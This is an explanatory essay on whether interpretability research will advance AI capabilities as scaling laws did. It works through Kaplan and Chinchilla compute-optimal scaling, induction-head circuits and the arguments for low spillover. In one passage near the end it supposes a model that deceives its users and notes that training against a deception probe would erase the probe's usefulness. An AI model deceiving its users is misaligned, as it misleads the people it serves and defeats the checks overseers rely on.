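# Is the scaling-law case a good guide to how much interpretability research advances AI capabilities?

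## What each field produces and what counts as capability spillover

Scaling laws and mechanistic interpretability both came from efforts to understand neural networks, the trained systems behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of data it learns from and the computing power (compute) used to train it. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a trained network's behaviour through its internal parts and their interactions. People worried about the risks of AI helped to develop both. Scaling laws then became standard tools for building stronger models, which raises the question of whether interpretability is likely to become one too. The answer matters to researchers deciding what to work on and publish, because a finding meant to make AI safer could also speed up development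 of the systems they worry about.

### Scaling laws and where they came from

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting each next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations, to lower the loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a wide variety of models, most of them at the AI company OpenAI's usual design of the time, the transformer. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The losses fell along simple curves called power laws. For model size, when data is plentiful, the curve is

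L(N) = (K/N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and K is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. That is a slow return: by this formula, halving the loss through size alone would take a model roughly 9,000 times as large. What made the result useful was its regularity. The trend in model size held across six orders of magnitude, so a developer could estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar curves for data and compute, and used them to work out a compute-optimal allocation, the split of a fixed compute budget between model size and data that gives the lowest loss. The shape of the network mattered far less. They could vary the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect.

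Several of these researchers went on to found Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that members of the company's future founding team developed scaling laws in 2019, and that the same team led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, "justified in part by these results". According to a footnote, the team was also motivated by the idea that AIs that could read and write would make it easier to experiment with systems that engage with human values.

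In a recorded conversation that Anthropic released in December 2024, one co-founder recalled that the scaling work belonged to OpenAI's safety team, which thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. Another said the purpose of scaling up the models was to make them capable enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Curiosity was also a motive. Kaplan (2025), in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, described asking "the dumbest possible question" for a physicist: if everyone says big data matters, how big should the data be, and how much does it help?

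These recollections come from people whose company now sells large models and who have some reason to stress the safety motive. Even if the recollections are accurate, they complicate the scaling-law case. If the founders wanted more capable models for safety research, then GPT-3 was partly a goal of their work and only partly a side effect of forecasting.

Researchers seeking better products measured scaling curves before safety-minded researchers did. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu reported power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They wanted to know how much data and compute it would take to improve the state of the art, and they presented this as a lower-risk complement to searching for better architectures.

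### What interpretability researchers look for

Developers write the procedure by which a network learns, but they do not choose what each of its parameters ends up doing, and usually do not know. Anthropic likens mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering an unfamiliar and possibly unsafe computer program, and hopes to one day audit models much as programmers review code. The field is still some way from that. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field's uses for safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

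Interpretability researchers start from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features rather than studying one neuron at a time. A feature is a unit, or a direction (a particular pattern across many neurons), that stands for a recognisable concept or property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the term is central to the field but has no satisfactory formal definition.

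A network may hold more features than it has neurons, provided that only a few are active at once. This idea, called superposition, motivates the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to turn a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuild the activations from that list. Each entry in the list is meant to represent one feature, and researchers try to name it by looking at which texts make it active. Sharkey and colleagues cite one entry that picked out acceptable English sentences more accurately than a standard dataset's official labels, but say that more often no small set of entries matches the concept a researcher needs.

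A probe, by contrast, is built to detect a property the researcher has chosen in advance. It is a small classifier that predicts that property from a model's activations. To build one for grammatical number, for example, a researcher would collect activations from sentences with singular and plural subjects and train the classifier to tell them apart. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

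To explain a network's behaviour, researchers also need to know how its parts work together. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation. The best-known circuit in language models is small enough to follow by hand.

### An example: the induction head

Transformers contain many attention heads, components that move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate its effect with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …". Treating each word as one token, the computation runs as follows:

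1. In an earlier layer, a "previous token head" copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came just before.
2. The model reaches the second "cat" and has to predict the next token.
3. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "cat", with the information stored at earlier positions. The match is at "sat".
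4. The head copies "sat" forward, which makes the model more likely to predict it.

Once "sat" is in place, the same computation favours "on", and this continues through the phrase. In general, after a sequence [A][B] … [A], the circuit raises the probability of [B]. It needs at least two layers because the induction head uses information that the first head has already moved. It does not depend on a stored list of common word pairs. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by giving models a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that familiar phrases could not help.

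Their larger claim was that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict text better when it has more preceding text to draw on. They measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. Across 34 transformers, they compared its growth with the formation of induction heads, and they also switched off individual heads. In models with more than one layer, most of the ability appeared in a short window early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. The evidence for their claim is strong and causal for small models built only from attention layers, but mainly correlational for large models.

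Kaplan, McCandlish and three other researchers co-wrote both the 2020 scaling-law paper and the induction-head paper, so a difference in how much the two findings helped capabilities would be hard to attribute to the researchers' intentions or skill. The findings themselves are very different. The scaling law relates loss to quantities that a developer must choose anyway, while the induction-head finding describes how a model does something it has already learned to do.

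### Capability spillover

Capability spillover is an improvement in what AI systems can do that results from research done for another purpose, here safety or understanding. This definition is a little hard to apply to interpretability because Sharkey and colleagues list better training and inference (running a trained model) among the field's goals. The comparison should still include gains that people deliberately pursue with interpretability tools, if those tools came out of work on safety or understanding. It should treat scaling-law research the same way, because the motives there were also mixed.

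Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, call such effects "capabilities externalities" and describe three routes by which they could arise:

- **Direct insight.** The research itself turns up something that improves a model. An attempt to make a network easier to interpret might, for example, also make it more efficient. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case where this had happened.
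- **Motivation for a new idea.** A finding prompts someone else's capabilities work. They pointed to two papers whose authors confirmed that induction heads had been a core motivation.
- **Support for capabilities work.** Interpretability tools shorten the cycle of trial and error. If developers could reliably detect whether a model had learned a concept, they could adjust its training sooner.

That was the record in April 2023, and much interpretability research has appeared since. Scaling laws do not fit neatly under any one of these headings. They gave developers direct insight into how to spend compute and helped them plan training runs. They also helped justify the cost of GPT-3, and a finding about a circuit is less likely to justify spending of that kind.

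Whichever route a finding takes, it has to get through five steps before it leads to a better model:

1. The finding suggests a change. It is most useful when it points to a lever, meaning a choice in design, data or training that engineers control and that the finding tells them how to set.
2. Researchers can test the change, preferably on small models and with a measure they trust.
3. The gain survives at larger scale.
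4. Developers adopt the change, which it has to earn against everything else they could be doing with their time and compute.
5. Nobody would soon have found the same improvement anyway. The part of an advance that would not have come about, or not so soon, without the research is the research's counterfactual contribution.

For a tool that only speeds up development, the change is to the way developers work, and the steps are otherwise the same.

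Scaling laws do well on the first four steps. They identify model size and the amount of data as things to change, loss provides the test, the formulas describe what happens as models grow, and the GPT-3 team acted on them. The fifth step is doubtful because Hestness and colleagues had published power laws for language modelling about two years earlier, so someone would probably have fitted them to transformers before long. We don't know how much time the OpenAI team saved, but even a year could matter in a field that moves this fast.

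The induction head also suggests building token matching into the architecture instead of leaving the network to learn it. Researchers can test that on small models. But transformers with two or more layers already form induction heads early in training, so a built-in version is worth having only if it uses less compute, is available sooner or works better than the learned one.

Outsiders have a hard time checking whether AI developers have adopted an interpretability finding. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up capabilities progress. If a company with a large interpretability team used a finding to improve its models, the public might never learn of it, so a short list of known cases is only weak evidence that spillover is rare.

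There are three main views on whether interpretability will advance capabilities as scaling-law research did. The structural view is that interpretability produces a kind of knowledge with low spillover, because engineers can seldom use an account of a mechanism to choose design or training settings. The maturity view is that interpretability has had low spillover only because it does not yet work well enough, so better methods would help capabilities as well as safety. The third view is that the scaling-law case cannot predict the effect of interpretability, because it is a single example and interpretability covers many kinds of research that may have quite different effects.

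## How scaling laws became instructions for training

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve for model size to models trained on plentiful data. But a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against the amount of training text, because a larger model uses more compute per token. To make that trade-off, the developer needs one formula that contains both.

### The best split of a compute budget

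Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the formula that most researchers now use. They worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens the model trains on, and L is the loss at the end of training. The loss has three parts:

- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict the next word in a text.
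- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by training many models and fitting the formula to their losses. The exponents a and b determine how quickly the last two parts shrink. If a is 0.34, for instance, doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of A/N^a.

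Training a language model takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To predict one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N per token. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations, but when Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with a fuller count for six models, the two differed by at most 10%.

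The compute-optimal allocation follows from these two equations:

1. The budget fixes the product of N and D, so choosing N also determines D: D = C/(6N).
2. Putting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown: L = E + A/N^a + B × (6N/C)^b. As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises.
3. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to N, and then multiplying by N, gives a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b. At this point, making the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller would lower the size term by as much as it raised the data term.
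4. Solving for N gives N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)). The amount of text is then D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b)).

E no longer appears because it is the same however the developer splits the budget. If a and b are equal, N and D both grow with the square root of compute. A developer with 100 times as much compute should then train a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much text.

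Hoffmann and colleagues got values close to this when they estimated the exponent for model size in three ways. Training models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time gave 0.50, training models of many sizes at each of nine fixed budgets gave 0.49, and fitting the formula above to the results gave 0.46.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind already had a language model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training. By Hoffmann and colleagues' calculations, the same compute would have gone further in a model of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training one at the top of that range on 1.4 trillion tokens, and named it Chinchilla. With the constants they published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28), the formula gives:

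| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Size term (A/N^a) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Data term (B/D^b) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

On this simple estimate, Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher, though Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only about 0.06 lower, but neither model could get below 1.69, and Chinchilla's loss above that floor is nearly a fifth smaller. Most of Gopher's loss above the floor came from training on too little text.

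The difference was much easier to see on benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also took much less compute to run, because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

The two models differed in more than allocation. For Chinchilla, the team also switched to a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), stored the parameters more precisely during training and slightly changed how the model splits text into tokens. In a test on a model of 680 million parameters, the new optimiser and extra precision alone gave clearly better results. The benchmark gap therefore probably overstates the benefit of better allocation, and we don't know by how much. A smaller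 experiment gives a fairer comparison. With a budget of 10^21 FLOPs, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of about the size their own analysis favoured (2.8 billion parameters) and one of about the size Kaplan and colleagues would have recommended (4.7 billion), using the same batch size, learning rate and proportions. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### Why developers could act on the formula

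The formula predicts the loss, which is the number that training minimises. Developers already record the loss in every run, so they could check a prediction without first inventing a measure or agreeing on what counted as success.

The inputs to a scaling law are model size and the amount of text, both of which engineers can set within wide limits. Engineers have used other theory besides scaling laws to choose training settings. For example, work on hyperparameter transfer lets them tune the learning rate on a small model and carry it over to a large one.

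Small training runs are enough to fit the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400, with models from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In their method with nine fixed compute budgets, the largest budget was about 0.5% of Gopher's. They don't report the total compute for all the runs. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOPs for one set of runs and the search for good settings that went with it. That is roughly 0.06% of the compute used to train Chinchilla, and from those runs they predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's budget to within 15% of the size that DeepMind chose. However, they knew what answer to expect, and the compute figure excludes several other experiments they ran.

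The approach also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a law, fitted to small training runs on particle-physics data, that predicted the losses of five larger models to within 1%. Those models used up to 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit.

Small training runs still take a lot of care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on a single chip. They got an accurate law only after a long search over hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64 there was a rough one, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a researcher who tunes them carelessly will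 mistake the effect of bad tuning for an effect of size. Scaling laws have made the large run easier to plan, but research is still expensive, and Lourie and colleagues point to evidence that experiments now cost developers more than final training runs do.

### The mistaken advice of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a different allocation. In their analysis, as compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27. A developer with 100 times as much compute should therefore train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

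According to Porian and colleagues, the advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and the later Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, as was Gopher.

Following this advice wasted compute. By the best current version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with a better balance of size and training data could have reached Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's compute. Researchers may even have been better off without the advice. Kaplan and colleagues remarked that, because of hardware limits, researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than would be optimal under their law. If Hoffmann and colleagues are right, this departure from the law was in the right direction.

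Two teams later worked out why the recommendations differed. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the difference to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because this gave tidier curves. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be most of a small model's, so leaving them out makes small models look much smaller than they are. As a result, the estimated best model size is too low when compute is low and rises too steeply as compute increases.

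Pearce and Song checked this by assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was correct and using it to simulate 20 models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. When they refitted the exponent without counting embeddings, they got 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. Both are close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. They then trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

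Porian and colleagues went about it the other way. They recreated the 2020 training set-up and corrected it one step at a time. On one dataset, they began with an exponent of 0.84. (Kaplan and colleagues' own figure was 0.88 before they adjusted it for batch size.) Three corrections brought it down to the value that Hoffmann and colleagues had found:

- Counting the compute used by the model's final layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. This is closely related to the problem that Pearce and Song identified.
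- Shortening the warm-up lowered it to 0.60. The warm-up is the opening stretch of training, in which the adjustments to the parameters start small and gradually grow. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same length for every model. Small models spent so much of their budget in warm-up that they seemed to need more text than they really did.
- Choosing the batch size, learning rate and another optimiser setting separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50.

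Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, namely that Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the later decline in the learning rate to the length of each run. When Porian and colleagues corrected that as well, the exponent moved only from 0.60 to 0.57. So Hoffmann and colleagues had been wrong about why their recommendation was better.

All of these errors are worst in small models. Using small runs meant the law took less compute to fit, but it also made the law misleading, and the mistake was hard to see because the curves looked so regular. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided much of the trouble by using larger models, most with more than 500 million parameters.

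The Chinchilla paper also contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of its data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. They found that the published constants did not match the data well. With those constants, the formula recommended about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had trained on 20. The published margin of error was also so narrow that justifying it would have taken around 600,000 training runs.

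There were two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants too much for print, and their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, as they later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues give these constants instead:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

With their unrounded values, the predicted losses become 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap less than half as large as the published constants imply. But the recommended allocation for Gopher's budget becomes about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to Chinchilla's. The faulty fit did little damage in practice because the other two methods had already pointed to a model of about this size.

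The recommendation of roughly 20 tokens per parameter has therefore survived a good deal of checking, but it is imprecise at larger scales. For budgets of 10^26 FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that their fit is consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes how, since 2022, developers have trained many models well past 20 tokens per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run.

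Developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' numbers for about two years, at great expense, without knowing that the numbers were wrong. They adopted them because they were specific, came with good evidence and settled something that developers had to decide anyway. This mistake is as informative as its later correction for a comparison with interpretability, because it shows that a finding can change how people train models without improving the models. A count of adopted findings would therefore not show how many of them led to better models.

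### How well loss predicts performance on tasks

Developers want a low loss because they expect it to make a model better at useful tasks. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that someone would have to check this, and Chinchilla's results show why. Its average scores were well above Gopher's, but it did worse on some tasks, scoring 32% to Gopher's 37% on college mathematics and 66% to Gopher's 83% on detecting dark humour.

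Such exceptions are common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it jumped suddenly, went up and then down, got worse, or followed no clear trend. In one comparison of two training datasets, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which dataset seemed to lead to better answers at a given loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that performance on some tasks improves steadily as models grow, while on others it levels off or gets worse.

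Researchers at Apple are more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. If Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing where necessary, their law is

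−log Q = A/C^α

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. For models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those in the fit, the predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The largest average error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

These results conflict less than they seem to. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted this law, they kept the data mixture and the number of tokens per parameter fixed, and left out any model that scored less than five points above chance. Leaving out those models is reasonable for finding a trend, but it means the method works best for abilities that small models already have to some extent. Developers and safety researchers also want to know about abilities that small models lack.

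van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get some information from models that score close to zero. They made each problem easier by degrees, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution, and found that accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. They then fitted one law to both compute and help, and used it to predict what a larger model would score with no help. In their most detailed test, the help came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced each token of the answer. Using only models with up to 10^20 FLOPs of training, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute. The true score was 25.9%. The prediction with hints was within 3 points, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low.

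So forecasts of ability are improving, but they started out much weaker than forecasts of loss and only reached this level, on a fairly easy benchmark, in late 2026. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ widely in how well they reason or follow instructions. Differences in data, architecture and later training all contribute.

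None of this seriously undermines the use of scaling laws for allocation. In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have much the same abilities, even if their size or architecture differs. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an exception, in which models with identical losses performed quite differently on tasks. But a developer choosing between a larger model and a longer run usually holds the type of data fixed and only needs to know which option will perform better. Loss is good enough for that, though it is a much weaker guide to what the finished model will be able to do.

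### The effect on investment

Scaling laws let developers get a better model from the same compute by allocating it better. They may also have persuaded people to pay for more compute, by giving funders a forecast of the returns on a larger training run. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, ten times as much well-allocated compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and the trend showed no sign of ending within the range they tested. They wrote that their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better".

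The effect on investment could be much larger than the effect on allocation. Developers can correct the allocation only once, and at Gopher's scale doing so was equivalent to roughly doubling the compute, but they can keep increasing their budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would take about 220 times as much compute as Gopher. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the formula, that budget would lower the loss from Chinchilla's 1.97 to about 1.88, a drop nearly four times as large as the one from Gopher to Chinchilla.

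There is some evidence that the forecasts influenced spending. Besides Anthropic's statement that scaling laws helped to justify GPT-3, Hoffmann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the field had been training ever larger models "as a result" of the 2020 power law. But Anthropic's statement comes from people describing their own past decisions, and the other is a remark in the introduction to a technical paper, so neither measures how much the forecasts mattered. Companies had other reasons to spend more, including GPT-3's abilities, competition and better chips, and researchers had been extrapolating from small experiments since the 1990s. We can't say how much smaller the budgets would have been without the 2020 paper.

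The technical effect depends on the recommended split between model size and data being right, and on loss ranking the options correctly. The effect on investment only requires people to believe that more compute will reliably make models more valuable. Kaplan and colleagues got the split wrong, but their work could still encourage spending because they were right that loss would keep falling. Loss is only weakly linked to performance on tasks, which is a bigger problem for investors than for engineers because investors are paying for what the model can do.

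What the scaling-law case can tell us about interpretability depends on how scaling laws advanced capabilities. If they did so mainly because engineers used them to decide how to train models, we should ask whether interpretability findings can be used that way too. If they did so mainly by attracting money, the closer parallel would be a finding that convinces funders of the returns to larger models.

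## The view that interpretability is inherently less useful for capabilities

Interpretability seems unlikely to attract money the way scaling laws may have. Hobbhahn and Chan expect it to create much less excitement about AI than other research does, and think it might even draw some people away from capabilities work. On the structural view, engineers mostly can't use interpretability findings to build better models, and this would stay true even if the methods improved a great deal.

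Four arguments support the view. They are fairly independent, so someone could reject one and still accept the rest.

### Knowing how a network works and knowing how to improve it

A scaling law predicts how a different model would perform if a developer trained it, whereas a circuit finding usually explains an already trained model. Calculus can express this difference exactly.

Let x be a choice that engineers control, such as the number of parameters. Training sets the values of those parameters, known as weights, and the finished model has a certain loss. Call this loss F(x). An engineer who wants a better model needs the slope dF/dx, which is how much the final loss changes for a small change in x. Scaling laws provide this. For the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, with the amount of text D held fixed, the slope with respect to the number of parameters N is

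∂L/∂N = −aA/N^(a+1)

Adding parameters always lowers the loss that the scaling law predicts, and the formula gives the amount. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, doubling Chinchilla's parameters lowers its predicted loss by about 0.017, and doubling its training text instead has almost the same effect. An engineer can use these numbers without knowing what any of the weights do.

A researcher studying an induction head in a trained model could multiply the head's output by a number s. Setting s to 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting it to 0 switches the head off. The weights stay fixed, so the loss is a function of s alone, H(s). If H(0) is much higher than H(1), the model relies on the head.

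This is a poor guide to improving the model. The slope of H at s = 1 is probably close to zero, because training could have strengthened or weakened the head by rescaling its weights, and would tend to do so if this lowered the loss. A head can therefore be essential to a model even though making it stronger would gain nothing. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the slope isn't exactly zero, but the training procedure already calculates which way to adjust every weight without a circuit diagram. H(0) can also mislead, because it is the loss of a model that learned to depend on the head and then lost it. A model trained without the head might have learned to do the same job in another way.

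To get design advice out of the finding, an engineer would also have to know how a design choice affects the head. Suppose that x changes the strength of the copying, s, and also changes other things about the network, r. Then

dF/dx = (∂L/∂s × ds/dx) + (∂L/∂r × dr/dx)

Switching the head off gives at best a rough idea of ∂L/∂s, and no information about the other three quantities.

In practice, someone designing a language model could read everything that Olsson and colleagues found by switching heads off and still have to decide:

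- how many layers to use beyond the minimum of two, and how many attention heads to put in each;
- how to divide the parameters between attention and the rest of the network;
- how much text to train on, and whether it should contain more repetition;
- what learning rate and batch size to use;
- whether to encourage more induction heads, or whether the model will form enough of them anyway.

A scaling law also leaves some of these open, but it settles the model's size and the amount of training text, which largely determine what the training run costs.

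The best reply is that interpretability researchers don't have to hold the weights fixed. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture and observed when induction heads formed, which amounts to measuring ds/dx for one design choice. They were testing an explanation, but an engineer looking for a better design might run much the same experiment. Engineers can also use a mechanism as a specification. If models need to copy from earlier text to use their context well, then anyone designing an alternative to attention that uses less compute knows that it must be able to copy, and can test for this on small models. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which are one family of such alternatives.

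Potts also rejects the idea that interpretability is mere analysis by definition. Potts argues that the best techniques tend to be ones researchers can use directly to improve models, and that counting those improvements as part of another field defines interpretability too narrowly. That seems right, but however we define the field, someone still has to find out how a design choice affects the circuit and everything else about the model, which takes more training runs. The runs used to fit a scaling law already include this step. So the first argument gives a good reason to expect circuit findings to take more time and compute to apply, but it doesn't show that engineers can't apply them.

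### Findings that apply to one model or one part

An engineer willing to run those experiments still needs a finding that suggests what to change, and most interpretability findings concern a single model, behaviour or component. Developers replace their models often, and a fact about one attention head may not hold for the next model. Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, give an example of how little even a large collection of such facts might explain, as part of a list of criticisms of the field that they don't necessarily share. In the example, every one of a model's millions of neurons has been labelled, including one that responds to whiskers at certain angles, sometimes to the letter A on a keyboard, and also to a kind of noise that is hard to describe. A person with all these labels still might not understand the model, and working out from them how to train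 a better one would be harder still.

Hobbhahn and Chan reach a similar conclusion in their advice on what to publish. They consider it very low risk to publish more evidence for an existing type of finding, such as "we found another circuit". They also think detection methods, such as probes, carry relatively little risk, because these usually have no major implications for how people build models. Foundational insights carry more risk, because they can lead to major changes in architecture or training.

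This ranking supports the structural view for most of what the field produces. It is less reassuring about the field as a whole, because Hobbhahn and Chan also expect a few findings to have most of the impact. Their example is superposition, the packing of many features into fewer neurons. They suggest that a major breakthrough in understanding it could lead to architectures that need a tenth of the compute transformers do. By comparison, correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice on allocating compute reduced the compute needed by roughly a factor of two at Gopher's scale.

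The factor of ten is hypothetical, and they say in a footnote that much would depend on what the solution looked like. A sparse coding scheme, like those sparse autoencoders provide, would be less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers that let researchers decode features everywhere in a network.

If the effects are this uneven, a good record so far is weak evidence about the future. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that five harmless minor publications wouldn't show that a major one would be harmless too. If, hypothetically, one finding in 200 led to a major gain, a run of 100 findings would include no such finding about 61% of the time.

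Findings can also apply more broadly than they first appear to. Induction heads form in both small and large transformers, so the finding is relevant to people who design new architectures. Interpretability findings aren't necessarily limited to the model studied, so researchers have to check case by case whether a mechanism recurs in others.

Under the second argument, a narrow finding could still help safety without helping capabilities, because safety work often doesn't require a way to change the model. If a probe reliably showed that a particular model was deceiving its users, the developer could decline to release it, even if the probe was useless for designing the next model. This advantage disappears if developers start training models against the probe's output, because they are then using the probe to change the model. Stephen Casper, whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan published with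 their post, thinks that much mechanistic interpretability may not be very relevant to engineers for either safety or capabilities.

### Competition from people who work on capabilities directly

Improving the way models train is hard, and many well-funded people are trying. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that someone who isn't trying to get more out of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, probably won't do so by accident. The commenter expected the same of work on mathematical proofs about machine learning and on statistical learning theory. This third argument is broader than the other three because it gives a reason to expect little spillover from any research with another aim, whatever kind of knowledge it produces.

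Interpretability may also be less useful for capabilities because detailed knowledge of mechanisms has historically been a weak strategy for improving neural networks. Hobbhahn and Chan write that most advances in capabilities came from a mix of high-level insights and trial and error. Woodside and Hendrycks list a similar criticism that draws on other sciences. Biologists know the mechanisms of evolution, but these leave many adaptations unexplained, and knowing the mechanisms of anatomy is of limited help in predicting whether a new drug will work. The alternative is to look for general rules that describe how a whole system behaves, such as scaling laws, which predict a network's loss without describing how the network achieves it.

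Potts often hears sceptics cite the "Bitter Lesson", an argument by the computer scientist Rich Sutton that simple methods which improve with scale always end up beating customised ones built on human knowledge. The sceptics say that if interpretability leads to customised designs, larger and simpler models will eventually overtake those designs.

Some recent evidence also suggests that interpretability tools can be no more useful than simpler methods. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt to see what changes. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This experiment tested predictions of behaviour, so it is only indirect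 evidence about improving models, but a developer with a faulty model faces a similar choice between examining its internals and using a simpler method.

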